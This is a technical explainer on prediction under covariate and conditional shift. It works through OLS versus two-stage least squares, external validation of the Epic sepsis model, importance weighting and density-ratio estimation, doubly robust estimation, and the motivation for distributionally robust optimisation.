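# Prediction under covariate shift: why regression and instrumental-variable predictors fail on new populations, and when distributionally robust methods do better

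## What it means for a population to shift

Under covariate shift, the people, patients or products that a statistical predictor scores have a different mix of recorded characteristics from those in the data used to build it, but the relation between those characteristics and the outcome stays the same. Machine-learning researchers treat this as one case of dataset shift, which Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009) define in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* as any difference in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs between building a predictor and using it. Textbook methods assume there is no such difference, but the editors suspect that almost every analysis of real data breaks this assumption somewhere.

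A predictor is a function f that takes recorded inputs X, such as a person's age and sex, and returns a guess f(X) at an outcome Y, such as whether that person has a job. A loss function ℓ(f(X), Y) measures how bad the guess is, such as by the squared difference for a numerical outcome, or by assigning 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one. Averaging the loss over a population P gives the predictor's expected loss in P, written E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)]. The expected loss of the same f can differ between the training population P, the distribution that produced the data, and the target population Q, on which someone wants to use f.

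Analysts see P only through a sample of n cases, so they cannot compute E_P exactly. Ordinary fitting, which the machine-learning literature calls empirical risk minimisation, takes the average loss over the sample as a stand-in and picks, from some class of candidate functions, the one that makes this average smallest. With linear candidates f(X) = βᵀX and squared loss, the method is ordinary least squares, or OLS:

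minimise over β: (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − βᵀXᵢ)²

A flexible function can fit the peculiarities of a sample, so careful analysts hold back some of the data and measure the loss there. This is a good check on E_P because the held-out cases come from P, and their average loss approaches E_P as their number grows. Adding more cases does not bring it closer to E_Q. Suppose a predictor is wrong about 5% of people under 25 and about 30% of everyone older. In a training population where 90% of people are under 25, its error rate is 7.5%, and a large held-out test should give a figure near that. In a target population where 40% are under 25, its error rate is 20%. Even a correctly run test misses this difference, because the held-out data contain no information about the ages of people in Q or anything else about that population.

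Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of the collection, points out that several quite different model structures can describe a static population equally well, including structures that get the direction of cause and effect wrong. We therefore cannot tell from good results without a shift which models will still work after one.

### The two parts of a joint distribution

Any joint distribution of inputs and outcomes splits into two factors:

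P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X) is the distribution of inputs, and P(Y|X) is the distribution of the outcome among cases with the same input. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. Under conditional shift, also called Y|X-shift or concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. The two can happen together, and *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) treats this as the normal case in real data.

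The example with the two age groups is pure covariate shift, because the error rate within each group did not change. Storkey's example is a forecast of lung cancer within five years (Y) from a person's recent smoking habits (X). A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, so it changes P(X). It should not change a person's risk given their own habits, if we ignore passive smoking, as Storkey does in a footnote. But if the ban also means that non-smokers breathe less of other people's smoke, their risk falls while their habits stay the same, so the ban also produces a conditional shift.

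Spam filtering shows how easily P(Y|X) can move when nothing about the individual items has altered. Imagine that a certain word appears in 40% of spam and 4% of legitimate mail. If half of all mail is spam, Bayes' rule gives a message containing the word a 91% chance of being spam. Let the share of spam fall to 10%, with spam and legitimate mail each looking exactly as before, and the chance drops to 53%. A filter that predicts Y from X has met a conditional shift, although what changed was only the frequency of the two classes. (The collection calls this prior probability shift.)

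Unrecorded variables have a similar effect, and they matter more for what follows. Write U for something that influences the outcome and is missing from the data. Then

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, U = u) · P(U = u|X), summing over the values u

so P(Y|X) is an average over U, and it moves whenever the mix of U among people with the same X moves. Take two states in which a 40-year-old with a degree has a 90% chance of being in work and a 40-year-old without one has a 60% chance. In the first state a fifth of 40-year-olds have degrees, and 66% of the age group work. In the second half of them do, and 75% work. Education operates identically in both places. A predictor that uses age alone still faces a conditional shift.

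Cai and colleagues created this situation using 2018 US census data. They trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict employment in West Virginia, deliberately leaving out educational attainment, and then applied the model to Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. When they added education and refitted the model on West Virginia data, without using any Maryland outcomes, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The experiment makes the method look a little better than it would in practice, because its designers knew which variable was missing, while an analyst would have to guess it from knowledge of the subject.

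Adding education to the table turns the conditional shift into a covariate shift, because the difference between the two states then shows up in P(X). So whether a change counts as covariate or conditional depends partly on the world and partly on which variables were recorded. The lecture slides *Language for Distribution Shifts* (2025) point out that an image usually contains everything needed to label it, so shifts in image data tend to be covariate shifts, whereas tables of people or prices usually leave out something relevant. The slides give the example of average rent for a one-bedroom flat, which is $3,075 in Manhattan and $1,050 in Pittsburgh. No predictor that uses the number of bedrooms but not the city can be right in both.

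### Confounders, instruments and two-stage least squares

A missing variable causes a further problem when it affects the inputs as well as the outcome. Statisticians call such a variable a confounder. Suppose X is attendance at a training course and Y is later earnings. Motivated people attend more and would have earned more anyway, and no survey records motivation. Qu and Kwon (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Instrumental Variables Estimation*, set out the standard linear model for this problem in two equations:

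Y = β₀ᵀX + ε

X = γᵀZ + ξ

Here β₀ is the causal effect, the amount Y would change if someone raised X by one unit and changed nothing else. The terms ε and ξ contain the factors missing from the data, and both include motivation. X is therefore correlated with ε (E[Xε] ≠ 0), and the OLS estimate of the course's effect includes part of the effect of motivation. A larger sample does not remove this bias, because the OLS estimate converges to a value other than β₀.

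The variable Z is an instrument, meaning that it moves X, is unrelated to the confounder, and affects Y only through X. For example, Z could be the result of a lottery for places on the course. Winning makes attendance more likely, the draw is unrelated to motivation, and employers place no value on winning itself. In the model, these requirements become two conditions. Relevance requires E[ZXᵀ] to have full rank, which for a single instrument and a single input means E[ZX] ≠ 0. The exclusion restriction requires E[Zε] = 0. An analyst can check from the data whether Z moves X, but the exclusion restriction involves the unobserved ε, and Qu and Kwon stress that tests for violations have fundamental limits.

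Two-stage least squares, or TSLS, uses the instrument as follows. The first stage regresses X on Z and keeps the fitted values X̂, the part of X for which the instrument accounts. The second stage regresses Y on X̂:

minimise over β: (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − βᵀX̂ᵢ)²

Because X̂ varies only with Z, it is uncorrelated with ε in large samples, and the estimate approaches β₀.

Econometricians built TSLS to estimate that causal effect, not to minimize prediction error, and in the training population it usually predicts worse than OLS. For example, let Y = X + U and X = Z + U, where Z and the confounder U are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The true causal slope is 1. In a large sample, the TSLS slope is close to 1 and the OLS slope is close to Cov(X, Y)/Var(X) = 3/2. When we predict Y from X in that same population, the mean squared error is 1 with the TSLS slope and 0.5 with the OLS slope. OLS is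 biased as an estimate of the causal effect, but it predicts better because a high X is evidence of a high U, which also raises Y, and the OLS slope reflects this association.

The association between X and Y holds only while the population's distribution stays the same. Suppose the variance of Z in the target population is 4. More of the variation in X now comes from Z and less from U, so a high X is weaker evidence of a high U, and the best slope for predicting Y from X falls from 1.5 to 1.2. Both equations are unchanged, but the new distribution of the instrument Z changes P(Y|X) because the confounder U is unobserved. Instruments matter for prediction because they can identify the causal slope of 1, which predicts less well in the original population but is the same in every population that obeys the two equations.

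### A sepsis score at new hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US vendor of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, a penalised logistic regression that scores a patient's risk from the hospital record. According to *Language for Distribution Shifts*, its developers used data on 400,000 patients in three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

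Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Their retrospective cohort study covered 27,697 adults with 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, and the model calculated a new score every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%). The AUC, which does not depend on the alert threshold, was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64). At a threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations, though both rates depend on the threshold chosen. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

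Results outside Michigan were similar. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results for this model from 11 sites and found an AUC of 0.65. Individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. Nine of the sites come from one comparison of networked hospitals, summarised in University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In that comparison, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once.

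Covariate shift may well explain part of that pattern, since very sick patients are hard to tell apart and some hospitals have more of them. The published figures cannot establish this, mainly because Epic and the Michigan team were predicting different things. Karandeep Singh, a member of the Michigan team, explained in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted cases billed as sepsis and dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and dropped scores from after a clinician had already acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong on its own terms. Redefining Y changes P(Y|X) even if every patient stays the same, so some of the fall from 0.76–0.83 to 0.63 may have nothing to do with new populations.

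*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital encounters in one health system, comparing the same scores against three accepted definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. Changing only the definition therefore moved the AUC by as much as 0.09, which is large compared with the Michigan gap of 0.13 to 0.20, though this result comes from a different model and may not carry over.

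Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) made a more telling comparison in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, running both versions at four US health systems under a single definition of sepsis. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. With one model and one label, a spread that wide has to come from the patients or from how the hospitals treat and record them, but it doesn't show which factor of the joint distribution changed. An AUC averages over all the patients in a hospital, and it can fall because hard cases have become more common or because the same recorded inputs now go with different outcomes. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, which the study lists among the possible reasons for its poor performance. Hospitals differ in when they prescribe antibiotics, so the same order may mean different things at different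 hospitals, which would be a conditional shift.

The second version scored 0.82 to 0.92 at the four systems. Each system had first tuned it on local data, but Epic had also replaced the regression with an ensemble of decision trees and trained it on a different definition of sepsis, so the improvement does not isolate a cause either. To separate the two kinds of shift, researchers would need to compare errors among patients with similar inputs, using records from the development and new hospitals that were labelled in the same way.

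### Five answers

Analysts who expect the target population to differ from the training population have five broad options. They can fit as usual, on the grounds that a model rich enough to capture P(Y|X) needs no correction when only P(X) changes. They can weight the training cases by the density ratio, which is how much more common each input is in the target population than in the training population, so that the fit concentrates on cases typical of the target population. They can define a set of plausible distributions, called the ambiguity set, and choose the predictor whose largest expected loss over that set is smallest. They can rely on causal relations, which should hold wherever the inputs come from, either by estimating them with instruments or by using a compromise such as anchor regression, which adds to least squares a penalty on errors that observed outside variables explain.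 Or they can follow the advice of Cai and colleagues and measure how much of the loss comes from X and how much from Y given X before choosing a method or paying for new data.

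## Fitting as usual, or reweighting towards the target

With enough data, covariate shift does no harm to a model that can express the true relation between X and Y, because that relation is the same in both populations. But a misspecified model, one whose class of candidate functions does not contain the true relation, must be wrong for some inputs. Ordinary fitting keeps its errors small where training cases are common and allows larger errors where training cases are rare, which may be where the target population lies.

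### A straight line through a parabola

Let Y equal X² plus noise, with X uniform on [0, 1], and suppose an analyst fits a straight line by OLS. In a large sample the slope approaches Cov(X, X²)/Var(X) = (1/12)/(1/12) = 1, and the intercept approaches E[X²] − E[X] = 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The fitted line is x − 1/6. Its error beyond the noise is the mean squared gap between line and parabola:

∫₀¹ (x² − x + 1/6)² dx = 1/180 ≈ 0.0056

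The line fits well. It is never more than 1/6 away from the curve, and if the noise is at all large, the misfit would be hard to see in a scatter plot.

Now let X be uniform on [1, 2] in the target population, with the same parabola. The same integral from 1 to 2 gives 241/180 ≈ 1.34, which is 241 times the error on [0, 1]. At x = 2 the line predicts 1.83, while the true mean is 4. The best straight line for the target population is 3x − 13/6, which has an error of only 1/180 on [1, 2], but OLS found the best line for the training population. Collecting more cases from [0, 1] would only estimate x − 1/6 more precisely.

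### The case for ordinary fitting

One remedy is to correct the model and fit it as usual. If the analyst adds X² as a second input, OLS recovers the parabola from data on [0, 1], and the predictor also works on [1, 2]. In *Lecture 3* of a short course on transfer learning, Feng and Tian (2024) explain why this holds in general. When the model is correctly specified, the true parameters give the lowest expected loss at every value of x, and therefore the lowest average loss under any distribution of x. The same predictor is then best for both populations. A misspecified model has no parameters that are best at every x, so its best parameters depend on how common each x is.

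This argument concerns what happens with unlimited data. With limited data, a cleverer method that took account of the target population might still do better. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that no method does much better. They studied maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters β under which the observed outcomes are most probable. (With normal noise of constant variance, this is the same as OLS.) The loss is ℓ = −log f(y|x; β), where f is the model's density for Y given X. For a correctly specified model fitted to n training cases, they showed that the excess loss in the target population, compared with the true parameters, is at most of the order of

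Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

Here S stands for the source (training) population and T for the target. I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices, which contain the expected second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, evaluated at the true parameter values. I_S averages over training inputs and I_T over target inputs. A large second derivative means that the loss rises steeply as a parameter moves away from its true value.

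The formula follows from two standard approximations. In a large sample, the errors in the estimated parameters have covariance matrix I_S⁻¹/n, so a parameter is uncertain if the training inputs carry little information about it. An error of β̂ − β in the parameters adds about ½(β̂ − β)ᵀ I_T (β̂ − β) to the expected loss in the target population. Averaging this increase over the errors gives Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(2n). For linear regression with noise variance 1, each matrix is E[XXᵀ] in its own population. Without shift, the two matrices are equal, so the trace is the number of parameters.

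For the parabola, a quadratic a + bx + cx² is correctly specified. The trace is 3 if the target inputs are uniform on [0, 1], like the training inputs, and 255 if they are uniform on [1, 2]. Ordinary fitting still converges to the right predictions on [1, 2], but it needs 85 times as many cases to be as accurate there as on [0, 1]. With noise variance 1, the quadratic becomes more accurate than the straight line on [1, 2] at about 180 cases.

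Ge and colleagues' second theorem gives a lower bound on the expected excess loss of any estimator, even one designed with exact knowledge of the target inputs' distribution. Near any given parameter value, there is at least one possible true value for which this loss is at least Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n). Maximum likelihood is therefore minimax optimal up to a constant, meaning that its worst-case loss is within a constant factor of the best worst-case loss any method can achieve. The high-probability version of the upper bound adds a logarithmic factor. Both bounds apply to the particular pair of populations being studied, which makes them more informative than results about the worst pair in a large family.

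Besides correct specification, the proofs require the average loss in the sample to have a single minimum, its first and second derivatives to settle near their expected values as n grows, and its third derivatives to be bounded. The lower bound also requires the information matrices to be positive definite and to change smoothly with the parameters. In practice, the condition to worry about is that I_S is positive definite, which fails when some combination of inputs never varies in the training data. The sample must also be large enough for the bound to apply. For linear regression with d standard normal inputs, the threshold is of order d when the target mean is close to the training mean and of order d³ when it is far away, so with 20 inputs it can range from tens of cases to thousands.

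The theorems do not limit how much more common an input may be in the target population than in the training population. In the parabola example, the two populations do not overlap.

Whether this result supports ordinary fitting for the models people use now depends on whether they meet its conditions. Ge and colleagues argue that large models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified. That is plausible, but a model with more parameters than training cases generally has many sets of parameters that fit equally well, which violates the single-minimum condition. They list both that condition and positive definiteness among the assumptions that future work should remove. They also cite a contrary result by Ma, Pathak and Wainwright on kernel regression, a flexible method with no fixed number of parameters, where unweighted fitting can be provably worse than the best method even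 though the model class contains the truth.

Extra flexibility also increases the data needed to predict well outside the training range. If the analyst of the parabola adds an unnecessary x³ term to be safe, the model is still correctly specified, but the trace on [1, 2] rises from 255 to 5,884, so it needs 23 times as much data for the same accuracy.

### The case for reweighting

Someone who has to use a straight line, or who does not know which terms are missing, can change the fitting instead. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, gave the standard justification for doing so. Write p(x) and q(x) for the densities of the inputs in the training and target populations. Under covariate shift both populations have the same p(y|x), so the expected loss in the target population is

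E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] = ∫∫ ℓ(f(x), y) p(y|x) q(x) dy dx

Multiplying and dividing by p(x) gives

E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] = ∫∫ [q(x)/p(x)] ℓ(f(x), y) p(y|x) p(x) dy dx = E_P[w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is the density ratio. The left side concerns a population with no recorded outcomes, and the right side is an average over the training population, which the analyst can estimate. The weighted estimator, known as importance weighting, replaces that average by its sample version:

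minimise over f: (1/n) Σ w(Xᵢ) ℓ(f(Xᵢ), Yᵢ)

Shimodaira showed that the density ratio is the best weight in large samples when the model is misspecified, whereas equal weights are best when the model is correct. Weighting was already familiar in survey statistics, where the people who answer a survey seldom match the population it is meant to describe.

If the target density in the parabola example is 2x on [0, 1], high values of X become more common but nothing falls outside the training range. The weight is w(x) = 2x, so a case near 1 counts about double and a case near 0 counts for almost nothing. The target population has E[X] = 2/3, Var(X) = 1/18 and Cov(X, X²) = 1/15, so the weighted slope approaches 18/15 = 1.2 and the intercept approaches 1/2 − 1.2 × 2/3 = −0.3. The new line, 1.2x − 0.3, has a target error of 1/300, which is two fifths less than the old line's 1/180.

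The old line's error happens to be 1/180 in both populations, because its squared gap from the parabola is symmetric about x = 1/2. A test on held-out data from the old population would therefore have given the correct error for the new one, but it would not have shown that another line predicts better there.

Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size, commonly measured as (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², which equals n when all the weights are equal. In this example it approaches n/E_P[w²] = n/(4/3) = 3n/4. Whether the better line makes up for losing a quarter of the data depends on n. With noise variance 1, large-sample formulas give the following target errors, which exclude the noise but include the error from estimating the coefficients.

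| Training cases | Line, ordinary fit (1/180 + 2/n) | Line, weighted fit (1/300 + 2.4/n) | Quadratic, ordinary fit (3/n) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.050 |
| 180 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 1,800 | 0.0067 | 0.0047 | 0.0017 |

Below about 180 cases, the unweighted line is the best of the three, even though it is fitted to the wrong population. Above that number, the weighted line does better than the unweighted one, but the quadratic does better than both, so the weighted line is never the best choice if the analyst can add the missing term. The exact tie at 180 is specific to this example, but the choice between a better model and a better weighting arises generally.

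Shimodaira found that the best weights for moderate samples lie between equal weights and full weights. He proposed choosing them with an information criterion, an estimate of the expected loss that allows for the variance. A simple option is to use the weights w(x)^λ, where λ runs from 0 (equal weights) to 1 (full weights). At λ = ½ in the parabola example, the fitted line is about 1.11x − 0.24. This line removes 80% of the excess error that full weighting removes, while the effective sample size falls by only a ninth. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best λ depends on the severity of the shift, the tail of the density ratio, the accuracy of its estimate, the noise and the degree of misspecification. An analyst knows few of these in advance, and so has to choose λ from the data.

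### What the weights require

Reweighting works only if every kind of input in the target population also occurs in the training population. If the training inputs lie in [0, 1] and the target inputs in [1, 2], reweighting fails because w would have to be infinite on [1, 2], where there are no training cases to weight. Feng and Tian note that almost all reweighting methods also require the density ratio to stay below some finite bound.

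Even where the ratio is finite, its variance can make the estimate unreliable. Suppose that the training inputs are independent standard normal variables and that each one's mean is half a standard deviation higher in the target population. With one input, weighting reduces the effective sample size from 10,000 to about 7,800. With d inputs, E_P[w²] = exp(d/4), so the effective sample size shrinks exponentially in d. With 20 inputs, it is about 67, and the few cases that happen to be high on most inputs at once determine most of the fit.

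The same shift barely affects ordinary fitting of a correct model. In Ge and colleagues' formula for linear regression without an intercept, the trace Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) rises from 20 to 25. They derived a similar formula for the weighted estimator, which uses Tr(G_w H_w⁻¹) instead. H_w is the expected second derivative of the loss in the target population, and G_w is the average of the squared weights times the outer product of the loss gradients, so large weights have a disproportionate effect. They showed that for a correct model the weighted trace is never smaller than the unweighted one. In the example with 20 inputs it is about 3,340, so weighting a correct model requires about 130 times as much data as fitting it without weights.

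Their guarantee for the weighted estimator also assumes a bounded density ratio, which normal inputs like these do not have. Feng and Tian cite a result of Cortes, Mansour and Mohri that weighting with the true ratio can still succeed when the ratio is unbounded, provided a measure of the distance between the two input distributions is finite. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) addresses the harder case in which the unbounded ratio must be estimated.

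Estimating the weights also requires a sample of inputs from the target population, though not the outcomes. A hospital considering a risk score usually has these inputs in its patient records. A developer who does not yet know which hospitals will buy the score lacks such a sample. The developer could at most guard against the worst reweighting in some set, which is one form of distributionally robust optimisation.

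Finally, the derivation requires p(y|x) to be the same in both populations, but real shifts often change it. When they do, weighting matches the target's mix of inputs but still uses the first population's outcomes for those inputs. In the earlier example of two states with different shares of graduates, no weighting by age would make the first state's employment rate among 40-year-olds match the second state's.

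### Estimating the density ratio

In practice, w(x) is unknown and must be estimated. Feng and Tian show that, for a bounded loss, using an estimate ŵ adds to the target loss at most a constant times the average of |ŵ(X) − w(X)| over the training cases. The obvious method, estimating p and q separately and dividing, works badly when there are many inputs, because density estimates are poor in high dimensions and dividing by a small, inaccurate number magnifies the error. It also makes the problem harder than necessary. For example, if the inputs are independent and only one of them has changed its distribution, the ratio depends only on that input, while each density depends on all of them.

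Several methods therefore estimate the ratio directly. One method trains a classifier to distinguish target inputs from training inputs. Suppose there are 10,000 training cases and 1,000 target cases, and the classifier gives an input a 20% chance of having come from the target sample. By Bayes' rule, the ratio for that input is (0.2/0.8) × (10,000/1,000) = 2.5. Any classifier that produces good probabilities will do, but when the probability is close to 1, the ratio is very large and small errors in the probability can change it substantially.

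*Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift* (Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, 2007) proposes another method, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP). KLIEP represents ŵ as a sum of bell-shaped curves centred on target inputs, with non-negative coefficients. It chooses the coefficients that maximise the average of log ŵ over the target inputs, subject to ŵ averaging 1 over the training inputs. The constraint is needed because ŵ(x)p(x) must be a probability density. The problem is convex, so every local optimum is also a global one. The analyst can choose the width of the curves by cross-validation on the target inputs, which are usually plentiful.

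Their experiments used five regression and four classification data sets with 7 to 21 inputs, 100 training cases and 500 target cases. They created the shift by accepting target cases with a probability that depended on one randomly chosen input. Relative to an error of 1.00 for the unweighted fit, the average error was 0.94 with KLIEP weights, 1.07 with weights from separately estimated densities, and 1.06 with weights from a logistic-regression classifier. Two of the three methods therefore did worse on average than no weighting, even though the data were built to satisfy the covariate-shift assumption exactly. KLIEP reduced the error on all nine data sets, but only by 1% to 14%, and the errors varied a great deal between trials.

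A newer approach is to estimate the ratio on a learned representation of the inputs. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) compares this with estimating the ratio on the original inputs, and its theory gives a faster rate of convergence for the learned representation. But the representation has to keep everything relevant to Y. If it drops a relevant input whose distribution differs between the populations, a covariate shift in the original inputs becomes a conditional shift in the representation, as happened when education was missing from the employment data.

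### Weighted cross-validation

A held-out test on training data estimates the loss in the training population, but choosing λ or any other setting requires an estimate of the loss in the target population. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) applies the density-ratio identity to the held-out test. Ordinary cross-validation repeatedly sets aside part of the data, fits on the rest and averages the loss on the part set aside. The weighted version multiplies each held-out loss by w(x) before averaging. Because the held-out case plays no part in the fit, the expected value of its weighted loss is exactly the target loss of a predictor fitted to the remaining cases. The proof holds for any loss function and any model, including a misspecified one, but it assumes that the true ratio is known and finite.

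In a simulation with 150 training cases, they fitted a straight line to a curved function, centring the training inputs at 1 and the target inputs at 2. They fitted the line with values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, then used either weighted or ordinary cross-validation to choose among the same fits. The mean target error was 0.077 with weighted cross-validation and 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation. Using the best λ for each sample would have given 0.069.

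The results on real data were more modest. The same three researchers used a classifier to predict which of two movements a person intended, from 14 recordings of brain activity from five people. Because brain signals drift between sessions, the researchers estimated the weights from unlabelled signals in the first half of the later session and tested on the second half. Weighting with λ chosen by weighted cross-validation beat the unweighted classifier on five recordings, lost on one and tied on eight. The gains ranged from 0.6 to 5 percentage points, on test sets of 30 to 126 cases. On six of the 14 recordings, no value of λ would have improved on equal weights.

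An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. If the effective sample is 67 cases, weighted cross-validation has about 67 cases' worth of information for comparing models. The researchers themselves note that unbiasedness does not guarantee good choices.

### Doubly robust estimation

An error in ŵ passes straight into the weighted loss. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2023), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, point out that flexible ratio estimates converge more slowly than 1/√n, the usual rate for the coefficients of a regression, and so drag the coefficients down to their own rate. Their remedy adds a second estimate, a flexible regression f̂ fitted to the training data, which acts as a pilot for the simpler model g that the analyst wants in the end. With m target inputs X̃ⱼ, they choose the g that minimises

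(1/m) Σ (f̂(X̃ⱼ) − g(X̃ⱼ))² + (1/n) Σ ŵ(Xᵢ)[(Yᵢ − g(Xᵢ))² − (f̂(Xᵢ) − g(Xᵢ))²]

The first sum uses f̂ to fill in the missing target outcomes and fits g to them. The second sum corrects for mistakes in f̂, using the training cases where the real outcome is available. To see why this helps, expand the squares and drop the terms that do not involve g. If f₀ is the true mean of Y given X, the expected value of the whole expression differs from the true target loss by

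−2 E_P[(ŵ(X) − w(X))(f₀(X) − f̂(X)) g(X)]

The errors in the ratio ŵ and the pilot f̂ multiply, so only one of the two has to be right. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust. If both errors shrink at the slow rate n^(−1/4), their product shrinks at n^(−1/2). Kato and colleagues also estimate ŵ and f̂ on one half of the data, evaluate the expression on the other half, and then swap the halves, which keeps overfitting in ŵ and f̂ from affecting g.

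Their guarantees hold in the limit of large samples. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (Lee and Ma, 2025) gives finite-sample bounds. With high probability, the excess target error is at most four times the product of the root-mean-square errors of ŵ and f̂, plus terms that shrink like 1/√n and 1/√m and terms that measure the complexity of the model class. The bound holds for any ratio estimate and any pilot with bounded values, including neural networks and tree ensembles.

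Lee and Ma assume a correctly specified g, which is a serious limitation. Under correct specification, fixed parametric models need no correction, by Ge and colleagues' theorem, because unweighted maximum likelihood is already close to optimal. The finite-sample theory therefore does not cover misspecified models, which are the reason people reweight. The support for reweighting those models is still Kato and colleagues' large-sample analysis.

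Lee and Ma also derive a faster rate of 1/n for correctly specified parametric models, and describe it as independent of the accuracy of ŵ and f̂. This claim is too strong in general, because at least one of the two estimates has to be good, as the product in their first bound already implies. For example, suppose Y = X exactly, with X uniform on [0, 1] and target density 2x, and we fit g(x) = θx with the useless estimates ŵ = 1 and f̂ = 0. Even with unlimited data, the doubly robust expression is smallest at θ = 2/3, although the true value is 1.

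The doubly robust estimator is worth using when the final model has to be simpler than the pilot f̂, for example because clinicians must be able to read it. Otherwise, someone with an accurate pilot could predict with it directly.

### Which of the two to use

Comparing the two fits is a quick first check. Both use the same training outcomes, so if the model is correctly specified, the weighted and unweighted coefficients converge to the same values, even when the ratio estimate is poor. A gap larger than sampling error, like the slopes of 1 and 1.2 in the parabola example, therefore means that the model is missing something. It is usually worth looking for the missing term before settling for weights, because a correct model works for every target population, not just the one used to compute the weights.

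Ordinary fitting is better when the model is flexible enough to be nearly right over the range of the target inputs and the training inputs vary enough for its parameters to be estimated precisely. It is also better when the sample is small or the weights are very uneven, even if the model is somewhat wrong, because weighting can add more variance than the bias it removes. When target inputs fall outside the training range, only ordinary fitting can be used, but its predictions there depend on the model's form being right where there are no data to check it.

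Reweighting is better when the model must stay simple and is visibly wrong, the training sample is large, the target population differs moderately on a few inputs, and the analyst has a good sample of those inputs from the target. Partial weights are then a sensible default. Weighted cross-validation is useful in more cases than weighted fitting, because an analyst who fits as usual still needs to estimate the loss in the target population, and noise does less harm when testing a predictor than when fitting it.

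## Guarding against the worst distribution in a set

Reweighting requires inputs from the target population before the predictor is finished, and it cannot correct a conditional shift. Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, describe a US e-commerce company that faced both a covariate shift and a conditional shift. In September 2013 it built a model to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year. Because this outcome takes a year to observe, the training data included only customers who had joined by September 2012. In October 2012 the company launched its first "buy one, get two free" promotion, and the mix of new customers changed. Large discounts sent by email, previously associated with a higher risk of losing a customer, became associated with a lower risk. On customers who joined between October 2013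 and February 2014, a neural network's AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.676. When the company built the model, it already had the inputs of many customers who had joined since the promotion, so it could have reweighted for the new mix, but not for the reversed relation between discounts and lost customers.

Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, needs no data from the target population. The analyst instead specifies an ambiguity set 𝒰 of plausible target distributions and solves

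minimise over f: max over Q in 𝒰 of E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

We can read this as a game in which the analyst picks a predictor f, and an imaginary adversary then picks the distribution in 𝒰 on which f does worst.

Playing this game makes the most sense when good results elsewhere cannot make up for a bad result in one place, as with a risk score at a single hospital. If the target distribution is in 𝒰, the predictor's expected loss there cannot exceed the value of the game, and no other predictor in the class has a lower worst-case expected loss over 𝒰. The analyst does not need to assign probabilities to the members of 𝒰. Duan and colleagues compare the accuracy lost under normal conditions to an insurance premium for protection when conditions turn bad. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*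 that requiring the target distribution to be in the set is a strong assumption, which generally requires further assumptions about the unknown distribution.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces DRO to several earlier ideas. In 1958 Herbert Scarf studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In 1973 Soyster proposed robust optimisation, which uses no probabilities and prepares for the worst value in a set of possible values. This can be far too cautious, because it gives a very rare value the same weight as a common one. DRO instead considers the expected loss under the worst distribution in a set. Scarf's version has a different weakness, because very different distributions can share a mean and variance. According to *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*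 (2016), the worst distribution in his problem puts all the probability on two levels of demand, and the resulting order does poorly under more likely distributions. Later researchers therefore built ambiguity sets from distributions close to the observed data.

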